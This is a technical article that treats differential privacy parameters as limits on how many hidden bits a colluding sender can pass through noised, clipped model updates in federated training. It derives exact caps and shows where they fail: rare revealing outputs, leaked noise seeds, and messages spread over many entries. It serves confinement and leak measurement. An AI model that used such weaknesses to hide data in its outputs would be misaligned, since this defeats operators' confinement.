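# Differential privacy guarantees read as bounds on covert channel capacity

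## What does differential privacy promise, and how is a covert channel measured?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from sensitive data. A computation meets the standard by adding enough randomness that the published output would look much the same whatever any one contributor had put in. Computer scientists introduced DP in 2006 to protect the people whose records go into a statistic. The same property restricts how much a contributor can deliberately communicate through the output, which makes DP a candidate for limiting covert channels, which are hidden ways of getting information out of a system.

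Suppose the operators of a computer system have isolated it, except that it may send out updates to a machine-learning model. An update is a list of numbers, each a small correction to one of the model's parameters, and a list with millions of entries has plenty of room for a hidden message. Costa, Pinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems*, showed that one participant in shared training can pass a hidden message to another through the shared model. The operators therefore need to know the maximum number of hidden bits one update could carry.

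### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program written by someone else and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leak the data by writing it to a file that its owner can read. Less obviously, it could vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program running at the same time could observe the slowdown. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send the information reliably as long as the effect is not zero, although a smaller effect makes transmission slower.

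Lampson used "covert channel" only for paths like the slowdown, which were not intended for transferring information at all. By that definition, an exported model update is not a covert channel. It is closer to his example of the bill for the program's services, which is a legitimate channel because the owner has to receive a copy. The program can encode the customer's data in the bill. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. Later definitions are broader. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a covert channel as any unintended or unauthorized channel within a system that lets "two cooperating entities" pass information against the security policy without either exceeding its access rights. The hidden part of an update fits that definition well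 enough.

The complete remedy in Lampson's note is to let the customer determine everything that goes into the channel. This works for bills, because the customer can compute the price from a published tariff. It is not much use for model updates, since an operator who could already write the update would not need the system. Lampson also mentioned a less demanding option for a customer willing to accept some leakage, which is to bound the channel's capacity. Operating-system security later took a similar approach. Gligor's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, described how to estimate the bandwidth of such channels with standard information theory.

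### Counting the bits

Information theory describes a channel by a table of probabilities: for each input, how likely each output is. Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, a doctoral thesis on leakage from computer systems, puts the secret at the input and whatever an observer can see at the output. The leak is then the observer's uncertainty about the secret beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With Shannon's entropy $H$ as the measure of uncertainty, this difference is the mutual information between input $X$ and output $Y$:

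$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.443 bits.)

The simplest noisy channel takes in one bit and flips it with a known probability $p$. Suppose the sender (the party or program hiding the message) picks 0 or 1 with equal chance. The receiver (whoever reads the output) then starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After seeing a 1, the receiver believes with probability $1-p$ that the sender sent a 1. The remaining uncertainty is that of a coin with bias $p$, which is $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, so the mutual information is $1-h(p)$.

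| Probability of a flip | Bits conveyed per use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

At $p=0.5$ the output is a coin toss independent of the input. Above 0.5 the figures rise again, because a receiver who knows that the channel usually flips the input bit can invert the output.

These figures depend on how the sender chooses the bit. If the sender transmits a 1 nine times in ten over a channel with $p=0.1$, the mutual information drops from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, because the receiver could have guessed most of the message anyway. Whoever sets a limit does not know how the sender will choose, so it makes sense to use the capacity, which is the largest mutual information over all input distributions. For the flipping channel, the mutual information equals $H(Y)-h(p)$. The entropy of the one-bit output is at most 1, which it reaches when both inputs are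 equally likely, so the capacity is $1-h(p)$.

By Shannon's coding theorem, capacity is the upper limit on the rates at which a long enough code can make the error rate arbitrarily small. A channel that flips 40% of its bits has a capacity of 0.029 bits per use, so reliable transmission needs at least about 34 uses per message bit. A sender with enough time may accept that rate. Capacity also differs from the probability of a correct guess. With a flip probability of $p=0.25$, the capacity is 0.19 bits per use, but a receiver who believes every output is right 75% of the time.

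### The guarantee, for a single bit

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the aim of differential privacy as a data holder's promise to a person whose data it holds that letting a study use the data will not affect them, whatever other information is available. In the book's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises a smoker's premiums. The smoker may well be worse off, but the premiums would have gone up whether or not this smoker took part, so differential privacy does not count the rise as a loss of privacy. It limits only the difference that one participant's data make. The same reasoning applies to a hidden message. If the receiver would have read something in the output regardless of what the sender did, the sender did not transmit it.

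A precise version needs only a single secret bit. In the set-up that Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, use as a warm-up, Sasha holds a bit, some noisy quantity $Y$ that depends on it becomes public, and Aditya tries to work out the bit from $Y$. Aditya can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm, with probability $P_{\mathrm{FA}}$, means announcing 1 when the bit is 0. A missed detection, with probability $P_{\mathrm{MD}}$, means announcing 0 when the bit is 1. Neither rate means much alone, since Aditya can get rid of false alarms altogether by always announcing 0, at the price of missing every 1. The guarantee therefore ties the two together. The release satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP if, whatever rule Aditya follows,

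$$P_{\mathrm{FA}} + e^{\varepsilon}P_{\mathrm{MD}} \ge 1-\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{\varepsilon}P_{\mathrm{FA}} + P_{\mathrm{MD}} \ge 1-\delta .$$

With $\delta=0$ this is "pure" DP, or $\varepsilon$-DP.

Textbooks usually write the definition in another form. For every set $T$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[Y\in T \mid \text{bit}=1] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Y\in T\mid \text{bit}=0] + \delta,$$

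and likewise with the two bits swapped. To get from here to the error rates, let $T$ be the outputs on which Aditya announces 1. The left side is then $1-P_{\mathrm{MD}}$, the probability on the right is $P_{\mathrm{FA}}$, and rearranging gives the second of the two inequalities above. The swapped version, applied to the outputs on which Aditya announces 0, gives the first.

With $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0$, the two error rates must add up to at least 1, so Aditya can do no better than ignoring $Y$ and tossing a coin. With $\varepsilon=\ln 3\approx 1.1$ and equal error rates, each must be at least 25%. The bit-flipping channel with $p=0.25$ meets this limit exactly. Each output is three times as likely under one bit as under the other, so the channel satisfies $\varepsilon$-DP with $\varepsilon=\ln 3$. In general, for $p$ up to a half, $\varepsilon=\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. At $\varepsilon=5$,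 the lower bound on equal error rates is below 1%, so the guarantee barely limits how reliably Aditya can read a single bit.

In Bayesian terms, pure DP also means that seeing the output cannot shift an observer's log-odds by more than $\varepsilon$ (Cuff and Yu, 2016, *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*). At $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, an observer who gave a hypothesis one chance in a thousand can end up giving it at most about three in a thousand.

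The parameter $\delta$ allows rare outputs that break the $\varepsilon$ limit. Suppose Aditya never raises a false alarm. Under pure DP, Aditya must then miss every 1, so no output can prove that the bit was 1. With $\delta=0.01$, Aditya must miss at least 99% of the 1s, and the output may reveal the bit completely in the remaining 1% of cases. Sarwate and colleagues note that a mechanism that publishes the whole record of one person chosen at random from $n$ has $\delta=1/n$. Practitioners therefore want $\delta$ far below $1/n$, which for many data sets means between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$. In a covert channel, an output that reveals the bit delivers a message with certainty, so the size of $\delta$ matters as much as that of $\varepsilon$.

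### Neighbours and the unit of protection

To cover real inputs, which come from many contributors, the definition applies the same limit to every pair of inputs that differ in one contribution. Such inputs are called "neighbours", a term the literature defines in two ways. Cuff and Yu, and Sarwate and colleagues, use it for inputs that have the same number of entries and differ in the content of one. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, compares a database with the same database plus one extra row. Ünsal and Önen (2022) present both definitions in their tutorial, *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*.

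The choice between the two neighbour relations matters for a covert channel, though it often looks like a technicality for privacy. Adding or removing an entry corresponds to whether a sender takes part. Replacing an entry corresponds to the same sender transmitting a different message, which is the relevant comparison for counting messages. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, and each step contributes a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a mechanism with $\varepsilon$-DP under add-or-remove has $2\varepsilon$-DP under replacement. (With a $\delta$, the parameters become $2\varepsilon$ and $(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$.) An $\varepsilon$ quoted without its neighbour relation can therefore be off by a factor of two when applied to messages.

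The guarantee also depends on the unit of protection, which is whatever may differ between two neighbours. For Dwork, this is one row, and each row holds a different individual's data. In machine learning, the designer can choose either one training example (record-level DP) or everything that one participant contributes (client-level DP, also known as user-level DP). Both guarantees use the same formula and report $\varepsilon$ in the same form, but they limit very different senders.

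### One round of federated training

Model updates are usually sent in federated learning, where many clients (phones, robots, hospitals) train one model together without handing over their data. With differential privacy, a round of training goes roughly as follows.

Each client starts from the current shared model and trains it for a while on its own data. The change in the parameters is the client's update, a vector $u_i$. Next comes clipping: if the vector is longer than a fixed length $S$, the clipping norm, the clipping step scales it down to that length. A component known as the aggregator sums the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise, independently in every coordinate, with standard deviation $zS$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier:

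$$Y=\sum_i u_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal N\!\left(0,\,z^2S^2\mathbf I\right).$$

With $S=1$, an update of length 5 has every coordinate divided by 5, while an update of length 0.6 is unchanged. The aggregator releases $Y$, or the new shared model computed from it, and the next round starts from there.

Sarwate and colleagues use an average to explain why clipping is necessary. If people may submit any number, one person can shift the average by any amount, and no mechanism can be both reasonably accurate and differentially private. Bounding the inputs limits the largest shift that one person can cause (the "sensitivity"), and the designer can then match the noise to the sensitivity without knowing anything else about the computation. In the federated round, adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most $S$, and swapping one update for another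 changes it by at most $2S$.

Clipping limits an update's length without changing its direction. A direction in a space with millions of dimensions can encode a lot of information, so clipping without noise would hardly hinder a sender. Noise makes nearby directions hard to tell apart, and clipping keeps the sender from overpowering the noise with a larger update. Both steps have to happen where the sender cannot skip or alter them.

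### When the owner of the secret wants it read

In the privacy story, Sasha wants the bit to stay secret and can design the mechanism to make Aditya's task hard. In a covert channel, the sender wants the receiver to recover the message and chooses the input to help, but somebody else runs the mechanism. Sender and receiver may have agreed in advance on a code that fixes which update stands for which message. They may also share a secret key that makes the message look random to anyone else who inspects the update.

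It would be reasonable to suspect that a guarantee devised for reluctant owners fails against a willing one. However, nothing in the definition depends on the owner's reluctance. Fix the key $k$ and take any two messages $m$ and $m'$. The code turns each into an update. If everything the sender controls lies within one unit of protection, and the other contributions stay as they are, then the two resulting inputs are neighbours under replacement, and

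$$\Pr[Y\in T\mid m,k]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Y\in T\mid m',k]+\delta$$

for every set of outputs $T$. The inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring inputs, including whichever pair the sender has found to be the easiest to tell apart. The receiver's decoding rule comes down to a choice of sets $T$, one for each message, and the receiver may use the key in choosing them. A cleverer code changes which inputs go in. It does not get around a limit that already covers all of them.

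The bound holds even if the receiver has unlimited computing power and knows every honest client's update exactly, and so can subtract them all. Cuff and Yu observe that, under the definition of differential privacy, the observer in effect has every entry of the database except one and unlimited computing power. However, the receiver must not know the noise. Dwork and Roth explain that the probabilities in the definition are taken over the mechanism's random choices, which the data's curator controls. If the sender or the receiver could predict those choices, for instance by learning the random number generator's seed, the receiver could subtract the noise as well and would be left with the exact clipped update.

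The link to capacity is close enough to write down. Cuff and Yu define a variant of DP directly in terms of mutual information, by limiting

$$\sup_{i,\;P_{X^n}} I(X_i;Y\mid X^{-i}),$$

where $X_i$ is one entry, $X^{-i}$ stands for all the others, and the supremum runs over every entry and every probability distribution on the database. They remark that this looks like the formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. With the sender's update as $X_i$, it is one: the supremum includes the sender's best way of choosing messages, and the conditioning on $X^{-i}$ gives the receiver everybody else's data. They also prove that $\varepsilon$-DP, in the replacement sense, keeps this quantity at or below $\varepsilon$ nats, which already turns a privacy parameter into a number of bits, if not the tightest one.

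Cuff and Yu warn that their formula limits what the output reveals about one entry to an observer who already knows the others. When entries are correlated, an observer who does not know the others may learn much more about that entry. In a database of people, correlation comes from friendship or family, but a sender can also create it by writing the same message into several entries. The bound still holds if the sender's message is in only one entry and the rest are independent of it, because a receiver who knows less about the rest then learns no more than one who knows all of them. If the sender writes a thousand entries, the bound for one entry does not limit how much the receiver can learn about the message.

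## How many bits can pass through an ε-DP mechanism?

At $\varepsilon=1$, an update with ten million parameters can convey at most 0.178 bits of hidden message on average, and so can an update with one parameter. Two conditions have to hold. Everything the sender controls must lie within one unit of protection, and $\delta$ must be 0. (Gaussian noise does not meet the second condition, so mechanisms that use it need a different calculation.)

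To get from the definition to a number like this, fix the other clients' contributions and any shared key, and write $P_x(y)$ for the probability of output $y$ when the sender transmits message $x$ (or the probability density, if the output is continuous). Under replacement, the guarantee then reads

$$P_x(y)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_{x'}(y)\qquad\text{for all messages } x, x' \text{ and all outputs } y.$$

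This is also the definition of local DP, in which each participant's data goes through its own randomizer and any two inputs count as neighbours. Theorems about local DP therefore apply to a single sender even when a central aggregator adds the noise. A cap that holds for every fixed choice of the other contributions and the key also holds on average over them.

Three upper bounds follow, each tighter than the one before. The looser two are also useful, because one limits individual outputs and the other is the right bound for add-or-remove neighbours.

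### The first cap: ε nats

Suppose the sender picks message $x$ with probability $w(x)$. Over all messages, output $y$ then has probability $M(y)=\sum_x w(x)P_x(y)$, and the mutual information in nats is

$$I=\sum_x w(x)\sum_y P_x(y)\,\ln\frac{P_x(y)}{M(y)}.$$

$M(y)$ is an average of the values $P_{x'}(y)$, each of which is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}P_x(y)$. The ratio $P_x(y)/M(y)$ is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and its logarithm is at most $\varepsilon$. The mutual information $I$ is the average of this logarithm, so $I\le\varepsilon$ nats, or $1.443\,\varepsilon$ bits.

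This argument does not depend on the number of messages or the length of the update. A longer update gives the sender more signals to choose from, but the output distributions of all those signals must stay within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of each other.

Earlier results were weaker. Cuff and Yu trace the first one to a 2010 paper by McGregor and colleagues on protocols in which two parties compute something together. That paper studied how much a protocol leaks about its users' inputs, which Ünsal and Önen call the information cost. According to Cuff and Yu, De then used McGregor's result in *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) to show that the output of an $\varepsilon$-DP mechanism has at most $3\varepsilon n$ of mutual information with a database of $n$ entries. For a single entry that is $3\varepsilon$, three times the cap just derived. De defines $\varepsilon$ with powers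 of 2 instead of $e$, so De's $\varepsilon$ of 1 is about 0.69 in the usual convention.

The $\varepsilon$-nat cap is a loose bound on the average information leaked, because it treats every output as if it favoured the true message by the full factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. Probabilities add up to 1, so a message that makes some outputs more likely must make others less likely, and those others are evidence against that message when they occur. However, the cap also holds for each output separately, which a bound on the average would not guarantee. Cuff and Yu also prove that $\varepsilon$ nats bounds a family of generalized information measures, including one based on the receiver's chance of guessing correctly.

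### The second cap: the radius of a ball

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes account of the outputs that count against the receiver. It is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first:

$$D(P\Vert Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D(P\Vert Q)$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The mutual information above is the average of $D(P_x\Vert M)$ over the messages, so it measures roughly how far a typical message moves the output distribution from its average.

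Cuff and Yu's Lemma 1 bounds this average through pairs of messages. $M$ is a mixture of the distributions $P_{x'}$, and KL divergence is convex in its second argument, which means that the divergence from a mixture is at most the average of the divergences from its components. Hence

$$D(P_x\Vert M)\le\sum_{x'}w(x')\,D(P_x\Vert P_{x'})\le\max_{x'}D(P_x\Vert P_{x'}).$$

So the capacity is at most the largest KL divergence between any two messages' output distributions. Cuff and Yu point to a geometric interpretation. A standard theorem says that a channel's capacity equals the radius of the smallest "ball" containing all its output distributions, with KL divergence as the distance. If no two points in a set are more than a distance d apart, a ball of radius d centred on any one of them contains the whole set.

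What remains is to find how large the divergence between two neighbouring distributions $P$ and $Q$ can be. Let $Z=P(y)/Q(y)$, with $y$ drawn from $Q$. Three facts about $Z$ are enough: it lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$, its average is 1, and $D(P\Vert Q)$ is the average of $Z\ln Z$. The function $Z\ln Z$ is convex, so its average is largest when $Z$ takes only the two extreme values. For the average of $Z$ to be 1, the value $e^{\varepsilon}$ must have probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. Cuff and Yu give the resulting maximum as

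$$\varepsilon\,\frac{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)(1-e^{-\varepsilon})}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+(1-e^{-\varepsilon})}.$$

The fraction simplifies a good deal. Its numerator is $e^{\varepsilon}-2+e^{-\varepsilon}$, which equals $(e^{\varepsilon/2}-e^{-\varepsilon/2})^2$. Its denominator is $e^{\varepsilon}-e^{-\varepsilon}$, or $(e^{\varepsilon/2}-e^{-\varepsilon/2})(e^{\varepsilon/2}+e^{-\varepsilon/2})$. After cancelling the common factor,

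$$D(P\Vert Q)\le\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}-e^{-\varepsilon/2}}{e^{\varepsilon/2}+e^{-\varepsilon/2}}=\varepsilon\tanh(\varepsilon/2).$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ the second cap is 0.667 bits, compared with 1.443 for the first. For small $\varepsilon$ the second cap behaves like $\varepsilon^2/2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ cuts it to about a quarter. For large $\varepsilon$ the hyperbolic tangent is close to 1, so the second cap is barely lower than the first.

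### When the neighbour is an absent client

The derivation so far has used replacement. Many guarantees in machine learning use the add-or-remove relation instead. Since converting to replacement at most doubles $\varepsilon$, the obvious remedy is to double it first and bound the information afterwards. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, did this in one of the early proofs that differential privacy limits mutual information. (Their bound also contains the entropy of the mechanism's output, so nobody can work it out from $\varepsilon$ alone.)

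Doubling is wasteful here. For any reference distribution $R$ at all, splitting the logarithm $\ln(P_x/R)$ into $\ln(P_x/M)+\ln(M/R)$ and averaging gives

$$\sum_x w(x)\,D(P_x\Vert R)=I+D(M\Vert R).$$

The last term is never negative, so $I$ is at most the largest $D(P_x\Vert R)$. We can take $R$ to be the output distribution when the client is absent. Under add-or-remove, every message is a neighbour of absence, so each $D(P_x\Vert R)$ is at most $\varepsilon\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, with the original $\varepsilon$. Two messages can be further from each other than either is from absence, so using a message's output distribution as $R$ would require doubling $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$, that would raise the cap from 0.667 bits to 2.20.

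A sender could also use absence as an additional message. This does not raise the cap, since the output distribution when the sender is absent has zero divergence from itself.

Under add-or-remove, the cap of $\varepsilon\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ cannot be improved in general. For example, suppose a mechanism has three outputs, all equally likely when the client is absent. If the client sends message 1, 2 or 3, the matching output has probability 2/3 and the other two have 1/6 each. Relative to absence, each message doubles the probability of one output and halves that of the others, so $\varepsilon=\ln 2$. A sender who uses the three messages equally often conveys exactly a third of a bit, which equals the cap at this $\varepsilon$. For other values of $\varepsilon$, the same design works with more messages, each of which raises the probability of a fraction $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the outputs.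 If that fraction is irrational, the design can come arbitrarily close to the cap.

### The exact maximum under replacement

With replacement neighbours, the second cap is about four times too large when $\varepsilon$ is small. It uses the distance between two points of the set as the radius, but the centre of the smallest ball containing the set usually lies somewhere between them. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for distributions that are close together, so halving the distance quarters the divergence.

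Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014) settled the exact value in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, though their purpose was the opposite of confinement. They assumed that data providers and analysts both want the released data to be as informative as possible, and looked for the mechanism that maximizes mutual information for a given $\varepsilon$. That mechanism is the worst case for somebody worried about a covert channel. They proved that some staircase mechanism is always optimal. In a staircase mechanism, any two inputs give each output either equal probabilities or probabilities that differ by a factor of exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$. They also proved that the best mechanism needs no more outputs than inputs.

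Two simple staircase mechanisms are optimal at the extremes of $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the best mechanism divides the messages into two groups of nearly equal total probability and releases a noisy bit indicating which group the message is in. When $\varepsilon$ is large enough, the best is randomized response, which releases the true message with the highest probability that the guarantee allows and otherwise releases one of the others at random. Both thresholds depend on how often each message is used. For values of $\varepsilon$ in between, the better of the two mechanisms always reached at least 75% of the maximum when Kairouz and colleagues tested 100 random distributions over six messages.

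Wang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation*, found the optimum for every $\varepsilon$ when all $d$ messages are equally likely. Their "$k$-subset" mechanism releases a list of $k$ messages. Every list that includes the true message is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as every list that leaves it out. The list conveys

$$I_k=\frac{k e^{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{d e^{\varepsilon}}{k e^{\varepsilon}+d-k}+(d-k)\ln\frac{d}{k e^{\varepsilon}+d-k}}{k e^{\varepsilon}+d-k}\ \text{nats},$$

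and Wang and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 states that the maximum over all mechanisms is $I_k$ for the best whole number $k$.

This looks unwieldy, but it depends on $k$ and $d$ only through the fraction $q=k/d$ of messages on the list. Divide the top and bottom by $d$, and write $m=1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ and $c=\varepsilon/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$. The formula becomes

$$I=c\left(1-\frac1m\right)-\ln m.$$

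Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $c/m^2-1/m$, which is zero at $m=c$. The maximum is therefore

$$c-1-\ln c\ \text{ nats},\qquad c=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

With few messages, $k/d$ may be unable to equal the ideal fraction, and the maximum is then slightly below the cap. As the number of messages grows, $k/d$ can get arbitrarily close to that fraction, so no smaller cap holds for every number of messages.

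At $\varepsilon=1$, the ideal list contains 34% of all messages and includes the true one 58% of the time. At $\varepsilon=8$, it contains about 0.23% of all messages and includes the true one 88% of the time.

### Can the sender do better with an uneven choice of messages?

Wang and colleagues' theorem covers only equally likely messages, but a sender can use some messages more often than others. Doing so gains the sender nothing, by a short convexity argument much like the one for the KL divergence.

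Take any ε-DP channel, any choice of $w$, and a single output $y$. For each message let $r(x)=P_x(y)/M(y)$, the factor by which that message makes $y$ more or less likely than average. The average of $r$, weighted by $w$, is 1. The guarantee also limits the spread of $r$: its largest value is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its smallest. If the smallest value is $1/m$, then all values lie between $1/m$ and $e^{\varepsilon}/m$. Rearranging the formula for mutual information gives

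$$I=\sum_y M(y)\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)\ln r(x).$$

Since $r\ln r$ is convex, moving all the weight to the two ends of the interval while keeping the average at 1 cannot decrease the inner sum. For $r$ to average 1, the upper end must then have weight $q$, where $m=1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. The inner sum is again $c(1-1/m)-\ln m$, which is at most $c-1-\ln c$ for every $m$. This bound holds for every output, so it also holds for the average over outputs.

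The argument also holds for continuous messages and outputs, with integrals in place of sums, so it covers real-valued updates directly. Wang and colleagues' mechanism shows that the bound $c-1-\ln c$ is attainable, so it is the exact maximum over all $\varepsilon$-DP mechanisms. A given mechanism may pass much less. For example, one that discards the sender's update satisfies $\varepsilon$-DP for every $\varepsilon$ and passes nothing. But knowing only that a mechanism satisfies $\varepsilon$-DP under replacement does not justify a lower cap.

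When $\varepsilon$ is small, $c$ is about $1+\varepsilon/2$, and the exact cap is about $\varepsilon^2/8$ nats. Kairouz and colleagues had derived the same figure for small $\varepsilon$ when the messages divide into two equally likely groups. When $\varepsilon$ is large, $c$ is almost equal to $\varepsilon$, and the cap approaches $\varepsilon-1-\ln\varepsilon$.

### The caps in bits

The last column of the table below is for a sender who has only a single bit to transmit.

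| ε | First cap: $\varepsilon$ | Second cap: $\varepsilon\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ | Exact cap: $c-1-\ln c$ | Randomized response on one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.0072 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.667 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 2.89 | 2.20 | 0.685 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 5.77 | 5.56 | 2.41 | 0.870 |
| 8 | 11.54 | 11.53 | 7.10 | 0.996 |

All capacities are in bits. The fourth column applies to an $\varepsilon$ quoted under replacement, and the third to one quoted under add-or-remove. Doubling an add-or-remove $\varepsilon$ and then using the exact cap is also valid, but gives a higher value, 0.685 bits instead of 0.667 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 7.10 instead of 5.56 at $\varepsilon=4$.

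At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the first cap is 80 times the exact one, so multiplying a small $\varepsilon$ by 1.443 greatly overstates the possible leak. At $\varepsilon=8$ the ratio is only 1.6. The exact cap there is 7.10 bits, or roughly one character of plain text per update. This is nearly 4,000 times the exact cap at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but still very small compared with the size of the update.

The last column is also an exact cap for one-bit secrets, because Kairouz and colleagues proved that randomized response is the most informative mechanism for them at every $\varepsilon$. It flips the bit with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At $\varepsilon=1$ this probability is 0.269, and the mechanism conveys 0.160 bits, or 90% of the cap for messages of any length. Randomized response on three equally likely messages at $\varepsilon=1$ conveys 0.1779 bits, which matches that cap to four decimal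 places. So at low $\varepsilon$, a sender gains almost nothing within one update from a large set of messages. At $\varepsilon=8$ a large set helps a lot, because two messages can convey at most 1 bit and getting close to the cap of 7.10 bits takes several hundred.

A program might have only a noisy reading of the secret it wants to leak, in which case its update contains less information about the secret than the secret's full entropy. For this situation, Asoodeh, Aliakbarpour and Calmon (2021) proved in *Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of Eγ-Divergence* that the output retains at most a share $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$ of the input's information about the secret. Under pure DP, this follows because every $P_x$ is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}P_{x_0}$ for any fixed reference message $x_0$. The mechanism therefore behaves as though, with probability $e^{-\varepsilon}$, it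 ignored the update and drew an output from the fixed distribution $P_{x_0}$, which conveys nothing about the secret. At $\varepsilon=1$, at least 37% of the information is lost, so an update that contains 0.1 bits about a secret passes on at most 0.063 bits. For a single bit under randomized response, Asoodeh and colleagues give a much lower surviving share of $\tanh^2(\varepsilon/2)$, or 21% at $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=8$, the general bound guarantees a loss of only 0.03%.

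### Why a small leak does not imply a small ε

All of these results bound the number of bits in terms of $\varepsilon$. Alvim and colleagues showed that an operator who has established that a channel carries very few bits cannot conclude that its $\varepsilon$ is small, even when those few bits are the channel's capacity and therefore cover the sender's best strategy.

In the counterexample from Alvim and colleagues, the output is almost never equal to the input. Consider the extreme case with 1,000 messages, where the mechanism releases one of the 999 messages other than the input at random. The receiver learns only one message that the sender did not choose, and the capacity is $\log_2(1000/999)$, or about 0.0014 bits. But output 17 is impossible under message 17 and possible under every other message, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the ratio of its probabilities. Alvim and colleagues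 give the matching output a small positive probability. As that probability shrinks and the number of messages grows, the capacity tends to 0 while $\varepsilon$ tends to infinity.

An erasure channel, which Cuff and Yu use as an example for another purpose, is more worrying than a channel that rules out one message in a thousand. It releases the full message with some small probability and otherwise releases a blank. If the message is 1,000 bits long and the probability is one in a million, the capacity is only 0.001 bits, but the receiver occasionally gets all 1,000 bits with certainty. An ε-DP mechanism with $\varepsilon\approx0.074$ also has a capacity of at most 0.001 bits, but none of its outputs can shift the odds between two messages by more than about 8%.

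The two mechanisms have similar mutual information because it is an average over outputs, weighted by probability. An output that reveals a lot about the input therefore contributes little if it is rare enough. The $\varepsilon$ in pure DP is instead a maximum over all outputs, however rare.

Cuff and Yu rank the kinds of guarantee by strength, calling one stronger than another if a tight enough version of the first implies any desired level of the second. Pure $\varepsilon$-DP is the strongest. Next comes a limit on the KL divergence between neighbours, and then a limit on the conditional mutual information between one entry and the output, which for a single sender is the capacity. The weakest is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP. The first two steps down are strict, because Gaussian noise keeps the KL divergence between neighbours finite but does not satisfy $\varepsilon$-DP for any finite $\varepsilon$,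 and the mechanism that releases 999 wrong answers has a tiny capacity but an infinite KL divergence between messages.

The last step can be reversed only if the set of possible entries or the set of possible outputs is finite. The bound on information then grows with the logarithm of the smaller set's size. Both sets are enormous for model updates, so that logarithm can be large.

Cuff and Yu prove that if the capacity is $C$ nats, switching from one message to another changes the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{2C}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exact cap is $C=0.00125$ nats, which limits the change to 5 percentage points. A receiver who sees a typical output would do little better than chance at guessing which of two messages was sent. But a capacity this low still allows an output that is impossible under one message to occur 0.3% of the time under another, and a receiver who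 saw it would know for certain which of the two was sent.

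## How often can the receiver decode the message correctly?

A limit in bits describes either the average leak over all outputs or the rate at which a long code can get through. Some secrets are too short for either figure to be much use. If the receiver only wants to know whether an event has happened, the whole message is a single yes or no, and the operator needs to know how often the receiver will decode it correctly.

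Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, gave two examples of channels that have zero capacity but still leak information. The first is a noiseless channel that takes twice as long to send each successive bit. The first bit takes 1 tick, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. Sending $n$ bits takes $2^n-1$ ticks, so the rate $n/(2^n-1)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, but a 4-bit message still arrives without error in 15 ticks. The second channel delivers 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. It specifies what a system may leak in terms of message length, transmission time and fidelity. They left the values to the system's designers, who can tighten them for more sensitive secrets.

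Both examples work because capacity per unit of time is a long-run average. The caps on mutual information derived above do not have this weakness, since they apply to every update separately, including the first. At $\varepsilon=8$, no sender can get 100 bits through in one update when the cap is 7.10. Fidelity is still an open question, though. It isn't obvious from "7.10 bits" how often a receiver would get an 8-bit message right, or a 1-bit message. The definition of differential privacy answers this directly. (The answers below assume $\delta=0$, since a positive $\delta$ can raise every success rate.)

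### One yes or no

Suppose that the message is yes or no and that the receiver initially considers both equally likely. With $\delta=0$, adding the two inequalities that Sarwate and colleagues use to define DP gives

$$(1+e^{\varepsilon})(P_{\mathrm{FA}}+P_{\mathrm{MD}})\ge 2.$$

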